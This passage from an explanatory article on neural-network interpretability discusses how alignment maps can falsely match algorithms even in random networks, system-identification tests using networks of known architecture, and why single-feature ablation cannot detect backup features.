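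Text inputs satisfy the first assumption, and the others are often plausible for large networks. But a proof that a map exists doesn't mean researchers will find it with limited data, so Sutter and colleagues also trained maps. On the task with two names, they reached 100% success using language models with random weights that couldn't do the task. A perfect score from an unrestricted map is therefore no evidence that the network follows the algorithm.

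Most researchers restrict the map to rotations or other linear functions, which excludes many of these false matches. The argument then depends heavily on the assumption that the network stores its variables along straight directions. The colour example shows that even a linear map is too flexible to support a claim about axes. In the flicker experiments, by contrast, fatigue in the visual system determined which directions changed together, and the experimenters could not adjust that to suit their theory.

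### Tests on known architectures

Researchers have no complete wiring diagram of how the brain codes colour, so they cannot check an inferred structure against one. With an artificial network, they can build the system first and then test whether a method identifies it.

Neuroscientists often compare a network with the brain by fitting its activations to recorded responses, or by measuring whether images that evoke similar responses in one also do so in the other. They commonly take a better score as support for the network as a model of the brain. In *System Identification of Neural Systems* (2023), Han, Poggio and Cheung replaced the brain recordings with activations from a network whose architecture they knew, and tested whether the usual scores would identify that architecture among a set of candidates.

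The method's success varied considerably. The scores also depended on factors unrelated to the hidden architecture, including which images the researchers used, and were of limited use in identifying its broader design. In an ordinary experiment, even if the brain's true architecture had been among the candidates, another candidate could still have scored highest.

Ablation tests a proposed feature more specifically than an overall similarity score does, but a negative result is hard to interpret. Some features that showed no specific effect in *Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* may have had backups, like the two units in the example that both hold 1. Removing features one at a time can't distinguish a feature with a backup from one the network doesn't use.
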